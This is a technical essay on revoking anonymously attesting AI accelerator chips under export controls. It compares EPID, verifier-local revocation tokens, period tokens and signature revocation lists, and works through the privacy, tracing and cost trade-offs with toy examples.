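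Camenisch and colleagues found a much more efficient way, based on electronic cash. Each device receives a dispenser that produces up to n single-use tokens per period. The tokens are unlinkable, but a device that exceeds its limit has to reuse one, which repeats its serial number. The verifier can then compute the device's identity from the two records and, with an extension, trace all its other tokens. Showing a token takes 35 exponentiations, or 13 if the limit is one per period. Honest devices sometimes repeat a token by mistake, such as after a reset, so the paper also includes a version that tolerates a fixed number of repeats.

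EPID with random bases has no such limit, and adding one to AI chips would require a new design. A limit would help a regulator considerably, because the company in the example would have to break into 5,000 real chips to imitate 5,000 chips. But it wouldn't expose a thief who uses each key at the normal rate. If someone extracts a chip's key and uses it to report once a day from the wrong place, the reports look like those of an ordinary chip.

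### Keys taken from Intel processors

Brickell and Li designed EPID assuming that revocation would be rare. In their 2010 paper, they reasoned that if the hardware protects the key well, an attacker can extract it only by a physical attack, and such attacks don't scale. According to the 2009 article, if attackers can easily extract keys, secure remote authentication is impossible, because a thief can always use a key before anyone revokes it.

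The largest test came with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel technology that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. SGX used EPID to prove to remote parties that an enclave was genuine. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, a software attack that read the contents of enclaves and extracted the machine's private attestation key without a laboratory. The damage spread so far because Intel's own attestation software also ran in enclaves and depended on the same protection, according to Computer Architecture Today.

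Schneier's *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX* quotes the researchers as saying that a single compromised machine is enough to erode trust in all SGX machines, because nobody can link an attestation report to its signer. A verifier that knows a key was stolen, but doesn't have the key, can't tell which reports to doubt.

According to sgx.fail, CacheOut, an attack published in 2020, had similar consequences. sgx.fail also demonstrated what an attacker could do with a stolen key. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, kept the discs' decryption keys in an enclave. The researchers took the attestation keys from an unpatched processor that was vulnerable to Foreshadow and used them to sign their own reports. They then ran PowerDVD's protected code outside SGX and contacted the server that supplies the decryption keys. The server could not distinguish their imitation from a real enclave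 and sent the keys. Brickell and Li had described almost exactly this theft to explain why an attacker might never publish an EPID key.

Revoking individual keys could not have fixed such a flaw, because anyone with an affected processor could extract its key in private, and Intel could not know who had done so. Intel instead issues patches for the processors and then carries out what it calls a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, after which attestation shows whether a machine has the patch. This remedy applies to all machines of the affected types, whether or not anyone has attacked them, so it is more like re-keying the group than revoking a chip.

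It is also slow. sgx.fail followed one flaw that allowed a complete compromise of enclave signing keys:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, stops admitting new machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel carries out the TCB recovery, which it had first planned for 7 March 2023 |
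| January 2023 | Expected date for popular servers and desktop computers |

During such a gap, Intel's attestation service may continue to accept unpatched machines to give their owners time to update. The patches reach users through computer manufacturers. For the six flaws the team examined, manufacturers took almost two months on average to release patches, and some products never received one.

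Even after a recovery, each verifier decides what to do with outdated machines. PowerDVD kept accepting them because few people will install a firmware update to watch a film. Secret Network was stricter, but this could not undo any earlier attacks. Its developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered by then were potentially vulnerable, an estimate that excludes attackers who deliberately hid themselves. Nobody knows for certain whether anyone used the attack.

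More recent attacks have targeted servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University had published a physical attack on the encrypted memory of third-generation Xeon server processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that they have extended it to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, so it does not promise that its products will resist them, and the notice announces no patch. The notice does not mention attestation keys, but a key is at risk whenever attestation software keeps it in memory that an attacker can read.

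These servers attest with identifying certificates rather than EPID, so a verifier could use the certificate to revoke a stolen key once someone discovered the theft. Anonymity makes a key thief harder to notice and exclude, but it doesn't cause the theft.

Intel's exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can rely on the provider to keep strangers away from the machines. sgx.fail likewise distinguished between a cloud provider's customers, who could not have exploited the 2022 flaw, and its administrators, who plausibly could have. Under export controls, the suspect is the chip's owner, so a regulator that relied on attestation would need accelerators that withstand the physical attacks Intel excludes.

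## Revoking a chip by a token kept since enrolment

An issuer can revoke a chip without waiting for a thief to leak its key if the issuer has kept, since enrolment, a value that identifies the chip's signatures. In *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (2004), Boneh and Shacham built a group signature scheme around such a value, the revocation token. They intended it for attestation in projects such as Microsoft's plan for trusted computing on PCs. The scheme's revocation is called "verifier-local" because the issuer sends a revoked chip's token only to the verifiers.

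### The token and the test

A chip's private key in this scheme is a pair (A, x) with A = g^(1/(γ+x)), where g is a public element and γ is the issuing key. The issuer computes the pair, so it knows A, which serves as the token. For each signature, the chip hashes the message with a random number to get two new elements, u and v. It then picks a random number α and computes

T₁ = u^α

T₂ = A · v^α

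The rest of the signature proves in zero knowledge that T₂ hides a genuine A and that the signer knows the matching x.

EPID blinds A in much the same way, as T = A · h₂^a, but its signatures contain nothing that would let the issuer check a guess about A. Boneh and Shacham's T₁ makes that check possible. A verifier with the token divides T₂ by A. If this chip made the signature, the result is v^α, which has the same exponent as T₁, and a pairing can confirm it:

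e(T₂/A, u) = e(T₁, v)

Both sides equal e(u, v)^α. With any other chip's token, they differ.

In a toy group of order 11, every element is a power of g, and the pairing multiplies exponents. Let the chip's token be A = g^4, and let u = g^2, v = g^3 and α = 5. Then T₁ = g^10 and T₂ = g^(4+15) = g^8. Dividing T₂ by A leaves g^4, and pairing that with u gives the exponent 4 · 2 = 8. Pairing T₁ with v gives 10 · 3 = 30, which is also 8 modulo 11, so the test passes. If the verifier tries another chip's token, g^7, the division leaves g^1, and pairing that with u gives 1 · 2 = 2, so the test fails.

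The right side is the same for every token, so the verifier computes one new pairing per list entry. A pairing takes longer than the exponentiation needed to test for a leaked EPID key. If each pairing takes half a millisecond, a list of ten thousand chips adds five seconds to every check.

Keeping u and v fixed would make the check faster but weaken privacy. For a given chip, e(T₂, u)/e(T₁, v) would always equal e(A, u), so the verifier could look this value up in a table. But anyone could also use the value to link the chip's signatures, even without a token. Slamanig, Spreitzer and Unterluggauer (2017), in *Linking-Based Revocation for Group Signatures*, therefore consider this shortcut reasonable only for special applications. Yue and colleagues see a similar problem in newer schemes with fast checks, whose signatures also contain linkable parts.

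### What the token store makes possible

An issuer that has recorded each token with the chip's serial number can revoke a chip whose serial number appears on an invoice, even if its key was never extracted. The issuer can also start from a suspicious signature and test it against each stored token until one matches. This works against a thief who keeps the stolen key secret.

However, the issuer can run the same test with tokens it has never published, and so trace chips it has not revoked. The store is also easy to steal because, at 48 bytes per token, the tokens of ten million chips take up only about half a gigabyte. In Boneh and Shacham's scheme, the issuer also chooses x, so a dishonest issuer could sign reports in a chip's name.

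Publishing a token lets every verifier trace that chip's past reports too, just as publishing an extracted key does. Nakanishi and Funabiki, in *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps* (2005), accept that this is sometimes useful against an offender but consider it undesirable in most cases, such as when a member has left the group voluntarily.

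### Tokens for one period

Nakanishi and Funabiki's remedy is to give each chip a different token for every period. They divide time into periods and publish a random element h_j for each period j. A chip's token for that period is h_j^x. When the chip signs, it picks a random number δ and adds two elements to the signature:

T₃ = e(g^x, h_j)^δ

T₄ = g^δ

A verifier with the token B = h_j^x checks whether e(T₄, B) equals T₃, which again takes one pairing per entry. If the manager revokes a chip in June, it publishes the June token and then a new one each month. Nobody can feasibly compute the May token from the June token, so the chip's signatures from May stay anonymous, a property called backward unlinkability.

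In the formal definition, an adversary tries to tell which of two chips signed a message. It may obtain both chips' tokens for later periods, but not for the period of the signature or any earlier one, and it may never obtain their private keys. The definition therefore doesn't cover a compromised chip whose private key x has been stolen. The thief can compute the chip's token for any period, including past ones, and trace the owner's old reports, even though period tokens keep those reports anonymous to verifiers.

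Within a period, a token still links everything the chip signs. If the manager published a token in mid-June, the token would also expose the chip's reports from early June. Nakanishi and Funabiki therefore allow revocation only at the start of a period, so an unwanted chip keeps passing until the current period ends. Shorter periods reduce the delay but require more tokens.

The chip computes more than under EPID, since signing takes ten exponentiations, some of them combined, and one pairing. The signature is 362 bytes at the key sizes of 2005.

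The published lists also grow, because every revoked chip needs a new token in every period. To shorten them, Nakanishi and Funabiki group the periods into blocks and add a second kind of token that covers a whole block. Suppose a system runs for 1,024 days, in 32 blocks of 32 days, and the manager revokes a chip on day 10. With daily tokens alone, the manager would publish 1,015 tokens. With blocks, the manager publishes 23 daily tokens for the rest of the first block and 31 block tokens, or 54 in all. Each signature grows by about 190 bytes and takes six more exponentiations. A revoked chip's later signatures also become linkable for 32 days at a time instead of one.

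The manager can also readmit a chip for some periods by withholding its tokens for those periods. A regulator could use this to suspend a chip during an investigation.

### Faster checks

Computing one pairing per entry is too slow for long revocation lists. *VLR Group Signatures* (Bringer and Patey, 2012) replaces the pairing with a faster exponentiation and keeps backward unlinkability. The verifier's work still grows with the number of revoked members, and a member's token for a given period still links everything that member signs in that period.

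In *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*, Lueks, Alpár and colleagues sought a revocation check whose speed does not depend on the length of the revocation list. They were working on electronic identity cards, and Belgium's list contained more than 375,000 credentials for just over ten million citizens. Their solution uses a named base g, as in DAA, and changes g each period, or epoch. The card sends R = g^r, where r is a secret revocation value inside its credential, and proves that the exponent in R is the certified r.

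All cards use the same base with a given verifier during an epoch, so a revocation authority can compute g^r for every revoked card in advance and send that verifier the list. The verifier then only has to look up R in a table, which takes the same time on average whether the list has ten entries or a million. Each list works only for its own epoch, so the verifier cannot use it to link older signatures.

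This design moves the computation from the verifier to the authority, which must make a separate list for each verifier and epoch. Lueks and colleagues computed 50,000 entries per second on one processor core with an efficient elliptic curve. At that speed, a list of 10,000 revoked chips would take a fifth of a second. Unlike identity cards, which have many verifiers, AI chips might have only one, the regulator, so the regulator could start a new epoch every minute.

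The card must calculate the base itself, because a dishonest verifier could otherwise supply disguised versions of a single base and link the card's answers. This calculation needs the time, but smart cards have no clock, so each card keeps an estimate and updates it from epoch announcements that the authority has signed. The card also records which verifiers it has dealt with in the current epoch and does not sign for the same one twice. Lueks and colleagues estimate that revocation adds about 0.4 seconds to a transaction of 1 to 1.5 seconds, plus 0.15 seconds to check the epoch announcement.

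The refusal is necessary because two signatures for one verifier in one epoch would contain the same R. If a location check needs several signed replies, either those replies will be linkable or the card must use several bases per epoch. Lueks and colleagues found that using several bases can also help a verifier recognise a card. Suppose there are ten bases, and a verifier has seen one card use nine of them. It then receives a signature from either that card or one that has used none. If it guesses the first card when it sees the tenth base and the second card otherwise, it is right 95% of the time. The card can hide which base it used, but the proof gets longer with each additional base.

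*Scalable Revocation Scheme for Anonymous Credentials Based on N-times Unlinkable Proofs* describes a scheme with a different trade-off. The time for a check grows only with the logarithm of the number of revoked users, but, as the title indicates, each user can make only a limited number of unlinkable proofs.

Long lists also take up storage, about 8 megabytes per epoch for 262,144 revoked chips at 32 bytes per entry. A Bloom filter, a compressed table that sometimes reports a match where there is none, would be much smaller. Lueks and colleagues consider an error rate of around one in a million acceptable. But an unrevoked chip that matched by accident would present the same R each time, so it would keep failing with that verifier until the epoch ended.

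### An issuer that cannot sign for its chips

*Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature* (Sanders, 2021) removes the manager's ability to forge reports. At enrolment, the chip chooses a secret s, gives the manager g̃^s, where g̃ is a public element, and proves that it knows s. The manager stores g̃^s and signs a row of entries for the chip, one per period. Each entry is s if the chip may sign in that period and 0 otherwise. To sign a report, the chip blacks out every entry except the current one and proves that it knows that entry's value without revealing it.

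To revoke a chip for period t, the manager raises the stored g̃^s to the power y^t, where y is part of the manager's secret key, and publishes the result. This token works only in period t, so the chip's signatures from earlier and later periods remain anonymous. The chip never has to update its key. A signature is about 300 bytes, and a public key for 1,000 daily periods takes 191 kilobytes.

Verifiers still compute one pairing per revoked chip, and a token still links all the chip's signatures from the token's period. Anonymity also depends on a mathematical assumption that Sanders formulated for this scheme, and an earlier version of that assumption was false.

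### The authority can still trace everyone

Jeudy and Sanders's objection to period tokens, that the authority "can still passively trace every user", applies to each of these schemes when the authority can revoke a chip against its owner's will:

| Scheme | What the authority keeps | How it can trace an unrevoked chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nakanishi and Funabiki | x for every chip | Compute h_j^x for any period |
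| Lueks and colleagues | r for every credential | Compute g^r for any verifier and epoch |
| Sanders | g̃^s for every chip, and y | Compute the token for any period |

The security proofs are consistent with this. In Nakanishi and Funabiki's proof, the adversary sees only the tokens it asks to have published, and Lueks and colleagues say they assume the revocation authority is trusted. Backward unlinkability therefore limits what verifiers learn from a revocation but does not limit what the authority can see.

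Lueks and colleagues also describe a version in which only the user knows r and reports it if the card is lost. Nobody else can trace the card, but revoking it depends on the user's report, and a smuggler will not report a diverted chip.

A better token cannot avoid this conflict. If an authority can produce a working token from a serial number without the chip's help, it can also do so in private and run the verifier's test itself. A designer can only make private use harder, by dividing the ability to produce tokens among several parties or by restricting when they can use it.

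### Splitting or sealing the store

Lueks and colleagues already separate some of the roles. An escrow agent generates r and gives it to the user, and the issuer certifies r without seeing it. The agent stores r under a credential number that the issuer assigned. If someone presents sufficient evidence, the agent passes r to the revocation authority. The issuer alone cannot trace anyone, but the agent can link the signatures made with any credential, and the agent and issuer together can identify the signer.

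The store can also be split so that no single agent has r. In the toy group modulo 23, chip X's secret is 3. Two custodians could hold shares 9 and 5, which add up to 3 modulo 11. For base 2, one computes 2^9 = 6 and the other 2^5 = 9. The product of these results is 54, which is 8 modulo 23, the value that belongs on the list. Neither custodian reveals its share, and no one can learn anything about the secret from one share alone.

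Slamanig and colleagues divide the power to trace differently. Many group signatures contain the signer's encrypted identity, and a special key can be used to check whether two encrypted identities match without decrypting either. A verifier sends each signature to an online revocation authority, which uses this key to compare it with the revoked members. Several servers share the key, and each comparison needs at least two of them. Verifiers receive only the answer, so they cannot link even a revoked member's signatures. However, the authority receives every signature that a verifier checks, and the method needs encrypted identities, which EPID signatures don't contain.

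In a split store for AI chips, the shares would have to be separate from the beginning. If the manufacturer generates the whole secret and divides it afterwards, everyone has to trust that it kept no copy. The chip would also have to prove at enrolment that the shares match its certified secret, and someone would have to record the correct serial number with them. Otherwise, the custodians could publish a token that matches no chip or one that excludes somebody else's chip.

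The custodians should have little reason to collude and should answer to different governments, since one court order could otherwise reach all the shares. But if every custodian must agree, the state where a smuggled chip ends up could block its revocation by refusing. Requiring, say, three of five would prevent a single veto, but it would also let any three trace chips in secret, with no cryptographic way to detect it.

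The authority could seal the store inside a secure hardware module that releases tokens only for future periods and logs each release publicly. Owners could then see how many chips the authority had excluded. This works only if the module can resist attacks by its own operator, and regulators face the same problem with the chips.

Deleting old data would protect past reports from a later theft or court order. Under Nakanishi and Funabiki's scheme, the manager could compute all of a chip's period tokens at enrolment, erase x, and erase each token when its period ends. For a million chips and 1,000 daily periods, 48-byte tokens would take up 48 gigabytes. The manager could still trace current reports, and owners would have to trust that it had erased x and the expired tokens.

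Cryptographers have also tried to build the conditions for tracing into the signatures. In *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (2025), by Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, signers remain anonymous until a set number of different illegitimate messages from them have been reported. The scheme is intended for moderating encrypted messaging. It would suit a chip that signs recognisably false reports, but a diverted chip whose reports are all true would never reach the threshold.

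## Revoking a chip by one of its signatures

A revocation token works only if somebody stored it at enrolment, and whoever stored it can trace the chip. EPID's signature revocation list can revoke a chip using a signature it has already made, without the token or the private key. Brickell and Li motivate this with their example of a film-copying program, whose author keeps the stolen EPID key secret but leaves evidence linking the program to one signature.

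The server can trace a content-protection key to the signature on the request for it because each device gets a different key, but only if the server keeps the signature from each request. The revocation manager then adds the tag (B, K) from that signature to the revocation list. From then on, every chip that signs has to prove that its own secret did not produce this tag. The stolen signing key can no longer be used to pass this check, although nobody has learned what the key is or which chip it came from.

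The manager may not know how many chips it is excluding. Suppose investigators discover 200 forged reports at once. They could come from one stolen key or from 200, and the tags don't show which. If the manager lists all 200 tags, every honest chip must prove that it made none of them. Listing only one is enough to stop a thief who has a single key, and any forged report that still passes must then come from a different key.

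### Proving that another chip made the tag

Let (Bᵢ, Kᵢ) be a tag on the list. A chip with the secret f has to show that Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f. Jeudy and Sanders explain that publishing Bᵢ^f for the verifier to compare with Kᵢ would make the chip traceable, because it would publish the same value every time for the same entry. With chip X's tag (2, 8) on the list, chip Y (f = 5) would add 2^5 = 9 to all its signatures, and anyone could link them. A verifier could also list the base of any old signature and check whether the chip's value matched the K in that signature.

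The chip therefore picks a new random number r, other than zero, for each entry and publishes

W = (Bᵢ^f / Kᵢ)^r

If this chip made the listed tag, the fraction equals 1, and so does W, whatever r is. If another chip made it, W is never 1, because the group has prime order. The verifier only has to check that W is not 1. In the toy group modulo 23, with X's tag (2, 8) listed and r = 4, the two chips get these results:

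| | Bᵢ^f | Divided by Kᵢ = 8 | W, with r = 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X (f = 3) | 8 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Chip Y (f = 5) | 9 | 4 | 3 | Passes |

If Y signs again with r = 7, it gets 8 instead of 3. Every unlisted chip is equally likely to produce any of the ten elements other than 1, so W shows only that the chip is not the listed one.

The verifier also needs evidence that the chip computed W correctly, since X could otherwise just send 3. Brickell and Li use a proof by Camenisch and Shoup for this. The chip sets α = r·f and β = r, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows an α and a β satisfying both of these equations:

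W = Bᵢ^α · Kᵢ^(−β)

1 = B^α · K^(−β)

Here (B, K) is the tag of the new signature. Because K = B^f, the second equation holds only if α = β·f. The chip must therefore use the same f in W as in its new tag, and the rest of the signature proves that the issuer certified that f.

Suppose Y's new tag is (3, 13). Y uses β = 4 and α = 4 · 5 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The first product is 2^9 · 8^(−4) = 3, the correct W, and the second is 3^9 · 13^(−4) = 1. If X, whose new tag is (3, 4), tried the same α and β, it would also get W = 3. But its second product would be 3^9 · 4^(−4) = 6 instead of 1, so the verifier would reject the signature.

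### The list comes before the signature

The chip needs the list in order to sign. An attestation therefore proceeds as follows:

1. The chip contacts the verifier.
2. The verifier sends a message to sign and the latest signature revocation list.
3. The chip checks that the list is authentic, then computes Bᵢ^f for each entry and compares it with Kᵢ. If any pair matches, the chip stops.
4. Otherwise, the chip signs the message and adds a non-revocation proof for each entry.
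5. The verifier confirms that a group member signed. According to Intel's documentation, it consults the revocation lists only after this step.

The verifier checks a chip's proofs against the list it sent, so a revoked chip can't pass by using an older list that lacks its tag. But the verifier can't check an old signature against a newer list, because only the chip could supply proofs for the added entries.

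A regulator that discovered a forged report could therefore block the forger's next report but could not find the earlier ones. It could ask every chip to sign again under the new revocation list. The forger could not do so, but that failure would not show which old reports were false.

In a location check, proving many inequalities would delay the timed reply, so the regulator would have to send the list before starting the clock. The chip could then compute each W and the random commitments in advance, leaving only the hash and a few multiplications for the timed reply.

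### Malformed entries

The list contains only the tags, so a chip cannot tell whether an entry comes from a valid signature. Listing whole signatures would solve this in theory, but Jeudy and Sanders think that having every chip verify them all before signing "would hardly be acceptable in practice". The original security model and most later schemes assume that a trustworthy party manages the list.

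A dishonest manager could shut down the entire group with the entry (1, 1). Since 1^f = 1 for every f, all chips would appear revoked. Chips can easily recognise and refuse this entry.

Other malformed entries exclude nobody but can be used to trace chips. As Jeudy and Sanders describe it, the 2007 version of EPID publishes three values for each entry instead of the single value W:

Bᵢ^r, Kᵢ^r and Bᵢ^(rf)

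The verifier checks that the last two differ. Suppose a dishonest verifier has an old signature with the tag (2, 8) and wants to know whether the chip it is dealing with made that signature. The verifier multiplies the 8 by the base, 2, and lists (2, 16).

Chip X computes 2^3 = 8, which is not 16, so X is not on the list. With r = 4, it publishes 16, 9 and 2. The last two values differ, so X passes. But the verifier can undo its change by dividing 9 by 16. The result, 2, matches the third value, which shows that X made the old signature. X's owner has no reason to suspect anything. The single value W prevents this trick because, with (2, 16) on the list, X's W is as random as any other unlisted chip's.

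The same idea does more damage in lattice schemes, whose tags contain small random errors. Jeudy and Sanders consider an attacker who adds a large known number to a chip's old tag and puts the result on the revocation list. In a careless design, the attacker could then subtract that number from the values in the chip's next signature. The small quantities left would not hide the chip's secret, so the attacker could learn about the key as well as trace the chip.

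In 2021 Sanders and Traoré proposed a stronger security model in which the adversary can put anything on the revocation list and chips that are not revoked must still remain anonymous. The lattice scheme by Jeudy and Sanders meets this standard, and they describe it as the only post-quantum construction that provably does so.

### Blaming the wrong chip

Anyone who has seen one of X's tags can make more of them by raising both parts to the same power. For example, the fifth power of (2, 8) is (9, 16), which is also one of X's tags because 9^3 is 16. Listing (9, 16) would exclude X as effectively as listing (2, 8), even though no signature contains (9, 16). A dishonest manager could list such a pair to hide which signature it had taken the tag from.

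Brickell and Li's manager therefore needs the whole signature and the signed message, so that it can verify the signature before adding the tag to the revocation list. If it published both, anyone could repeat the check. Verifying the signature also protects X from outsiders, who can compute new tags for X but can't produce a valid signature containing them without X's key.

Jeudy and Sanders define this protection, called non-frameability, through a game in which the adversary holds even the issuer's secret key. The adversary may enrol its own chips, extract keys from others and request signatures from honest chips. It wins if it produces a valid signature that an honest chip never made but that would revoke that chip if put on the revocation list.

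In Jeudy and Sanders's own scheme, a defence against tracing can make framing easier. To stop attackers from altering old tags, a chip refuses to sign if the revocation list contains a random seed it has used before. With this rule alone, an attacker could copy the seed from an honest chip's signature into the attacker's own signature and then misbehave. An honest verifier would list the attacker's signature, and from then on the honest chip would refuse to sign. Jeudy and Sanders prevent this denial of service by having each signature include a value computed from the seed and the chip's secret, with a proof that the value is correct. With this addition, a chip refuses only if both the seed and the value are its own.

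An attacker who obtains a chip's private key can also frame the chip. *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, considers hardware with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor could generate the "random" numbers in the chip's signatures so that they encode its private key. Someone who knew the encoding could recover the key, sign false reports in the chip's name, and have it revoked.

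The proposed remedy is a separate device, the sanitizer, which sits between the chip and the outside world and re-randomises every signature. It also contributes randomness to the chip's secret at enrolment, because the manufacturer could otherwise build in a secret it already knew. The sanitizer holds no secrets, so nobody can steal anything useful from it. It can run on a company's network gateway and come from a different manufacturer than the chip. An AI data centre that distrusted a foreign chipmaker could use one, but the extra step would add delay to location checks.

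No cryptographic check can establish that the maker of a valid signature did anything wrong. In the film example, both the device and the server know the content-protection key. If someone steals the server's records and builds a copying program from them, the program can be traced to an honest customer's signature. The manager can't ask the customer for an explanation because it doesn't know who the customer is. To contest the entry, owners who find their chip on the list would have to prove that the listed tag is theirs, giving up their anonymity for that signature.

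### One central list or many

Intel's guide to the EPID ecosystem states that the only available issuer is an Intel subsidiary, the Intel Key Generation Facility, and that device makers must get their revocation lists from it.

Under a central list, one bad signature can exclude a chip everywhere. But a verifier that catches a chip cheating has to persuade the manager to revoke it, and has to keep accepting the chip until the manager acts. In Brickell and Li's 2007 model, the manager can revoke any group member, either at its own discretion or on the issuer's recommendation.

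Jeudy and Sanders consider it more natural for a service to keep its own list. The service already has the misbehaving user's signature, so it can list the tag at once. Other services still accept the chip until they list one of its signatures too. Verifiers can share entries if they wish, since a listed tag works with any verifier in the group, unlike a K blocked on DAA's named base.

Separate lists force chips to deal with many list keepers, any of which might be dishonest. Sanders and Traoré designed their model for this case. For AI chips, even a single central list could raise the same problem. A regulator that ran the location checks and the list would be both verifier and manager, with a strong interest in tracing chips. Owners could hardly treat it as the neutral manager that the original model assumes.

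Jeudy and Sanders point out that a central manager could also collect a tag from each chip at enrolment and list it later, without having to wait for a suspicious signature. Such a tag is safer to store than a revocation token, because whoever holds it cannot recognise the chip's signatures unless the chip takes part.

### What a refusal gives away

Listing a tag doesn't make the chip's earlier signatures linkable, because matching that tag with the chip's other tags is as hard as before. The chip therefore loses much less privacy than it would if its private key were listed.

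Brickell and Li also wanted owners to be able to check whether their chip is on the revocation list. But a thief with several stolen keys can download the list, test each key in private, and use only the ones that still pass, so the verifiers would never see a failed attempt.

A chip that finds its own tag on the list should stop without sending a signature. If it sent one anyway, W would equal 1 for one entry, and the verifier could link the chip to the signature listed there. Under the 2007 protocol, a verifier sees only that the exchange ended early, so it can't tell whether the other party was a revoked chip or had never been a member of the group.

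A verifier that writes its own revocation list can use a machine's refusals to find out which stored report came from it. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 stored reports and a connection to one known machine, and exactly one of the reports came from that machine. The regulator puts the tags from half of the reports on the list and asks the machine to sign. If the machine refuses, its report is in that half; if it signs, the report is in the other half. The regulator keeps halving the remaining reports this way and finds the right one in about ten rounds. This works with well-formed list entries and without breaking any cryptography.

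The formal definitions of anonymity don't cover this test. Brickell and Li don't allow the adversary to put the signature in question on later revocation lists. In Jeudy and Sanders's model, the adversary requests a signature from a random unrevoked chip, so it never sees a particular machine refuse to sign.

Chips could make the test harder by accepting only lists signed by an independent manager and remembering the latest version number. The manager could publish every version, with the full signature behind each entry. A regulator would then need the manager's help to show one machine a special list or swap tags in and out between requests, and doing so would leave a public record. If each verifier kept its own list, the chip would have to remember a version number for each one, and no independent party would check what the lists contained.

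## What it costs to prove a chip is not on the list

Under EPID, every signature from every chip must include one non-revocation proof per entry on the signature revocation list, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. In Brickell and Li's 2010 scheme, the chip performs three exponentiations per entry and the verifier performs two. The basic signature takes the chip four, so the proofs for a two-entry list take more computation than the signature itself.

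Brickell and Li accept this extra computation because they expect hardware revocation to be rare. They call the scheme efficient "if revocation list is small", and the list in their example has ten entries. For a list of that length, they find EPID around 25% more efficient than Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC), a 2007 scheme by Tsang and colleagues for blocking anonymous users who misbehave. The advantage comes entirely from the basic signature, which takes four exponentiations in EPID and ten in BLAC. Batched proofs add two exponentiations per entry in both schemes, so with ten entries a signer performs 24 under EPID and 30 under BLAC. With 1,000 entries the totals are 2,004 and 2,010, a difference of about 0.3%.

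### Batching the proofs

A chip can batch the proofs by using the same random number r for the whole list, which reduces the work per entry to two exponentiations for the chip and one for the verifier. The chip still publishes and proves a separate W = (Bᵢ^f / Kᵢ)^r for each entry. But α = r·f and β = r are now the same for every entry, so the chip proves the equation that ties the proof to its new tag, 1 = B^α · K^(−β), only once.

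Batching also shortens the signature. On a 256-bit curve, an unbatched proof adds about 130 bytes per entry, for W, a challenge and two answers. A batched proof with a shared r adds only W, which is about 33 bytes per entry.

Sharing r weakens the protection against malformed entries, however. Suppose a dishonest verifier has the old tag (2, 8) from the toy group modulo 23. It multiplies the 8 by 8 once and then again, and lists the results, (2, 18) and (2, 6). With r = 4, the two chips publish these values:

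| | W for (2, 18) | W for (2, 6) | Square of the first W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X (f = 3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Chip Y (f = 5) | 13 | 18 | 8 |

The second W is the square of the first only if the chip made the old tag, so the verifier learns that chip X made it. With a separate r for each entry, the two values would not be related in this way. This kind of batching is therefore safe only if whoever manages the list can be trusted.

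Henry and Goldberg developed more elaborate batch proofs for BLAC in a suite of protocols called BLACRONYM, which they report is substantially faster and needs much less bandwidth. In EPID, batching reduces the work for each entry, but a list twice as long still takes about twice as much work.

### Ten, a thousand and 450,000 entries

The time this takes depends on where the chip does the arithmetic. The table below assumes 0.1 milliseconds per exponentiation on a fast processor core and 10 milliseconds on a small security module. Both are round numbers for illustration, because Brickell and Li count operations but give no timings. The length of the longest list is based on one estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, and assumes the regulator has a signature from each chip.

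| Entries | Exponentiations by the chip | Time on a fast core | Time on a security module | Verifier's time on a fast core | Added to the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 2 milliseconds | 1.3 KB |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 130 KB |
| 450,000 | 1.35 million | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 3 hours 45 minutes | 90 seconds | 58 MB |

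These are the unbatched figures. Batching would reduce the chip's time by a third and the verifier's by half.

The security module can't pass α and β to a faster processor to do the work, because anyone who has both can divide α by β to get the chip's secret f. An accelerator that keeps its key in a small module may therefore be limited to the slower times, even if the rest of the chip is fast.

A chip that reports once a day can handle even the longest list. Preparing the proofs takes two minutes on one core, which is less than 0.2% of a day, and the chip can do it while idle. A security module would be busy for about 16% of the day, which is awkward but possible. The regulator has more work because it has to check every chip's reports. If a million chips reported daily using the longest list, the regulator would need more than 1,000 cores running around the clock and would receive 58 terabytes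 of proofs a day. With a list of 1,000 entries, it would need only three cores and would receive 130 gigabytes a day.

If a chip has to attest at every connection, the list must be much shorter. A fast core could handle about 330 entries while keeping the added delay below a tenth of a second, and a security module could handle only three. Preparing proofs in advance helps with short bursts of connections, but each proof works for only one signature, because sending the same W twice would make the chip's signatures linkable. With 450,000 entries, a core that did nothing else could prepare proofs for 640 connections a day.

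Brickell and Li's assumption is therefore reasonable for their purpose, because a list of keys that attackers extract one at a time in a laboratory could stay short for years. But a list of smuggled chips could reach hundreds of thousands of entries, and each entry would add to the work every honest owner must do to prove a chip is not on the list.

### Smaller groups

The simplest way to reduce the work is to divide the chips into groups, each with its own public key and revocation list. A chip then proves only that it made none of the signatures on its group's list. The manager can tell which list an unwanted signature belongs on because the signature verifies under only one group's key.

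Suppose 450,000 of ten million chips are revoked. If the manufacturer assigns the chips at random to 450 groups, each group has about 22,000 chips and 1,000 list entries. Signing then takes 0.3 seconds on a fast core instead of more than two minutes.

Grouping reduces anonymity because each signature now shows which group the chip belongs to. The chip is hidden among 22,000 others instead of ten million. A verifier often knows more than the chip's group, which can narrow the set further. For example, if a small data centre has only one chip from group 37, every report from that data centre under group 37's key must be from that chip.

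Changing the number of groups does not avoid this trade-off. When 4.5% of the chips are revoked, a group of any size has 45 list entries for every 1,000 chips, so halving the work of proving a chip is not on the list also halves the number of chips in its anonymity group.

The manufacturer can avoid two problems by assigning chips to groups at random instead of by production batch, though grouping by batch would be convenient. A batch may go mostly to one customer, so the group would reveal the owner. Smuggled chips might also come from a few batches, which would give some groups very long lists and others nearly empty ones.

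### A limited window

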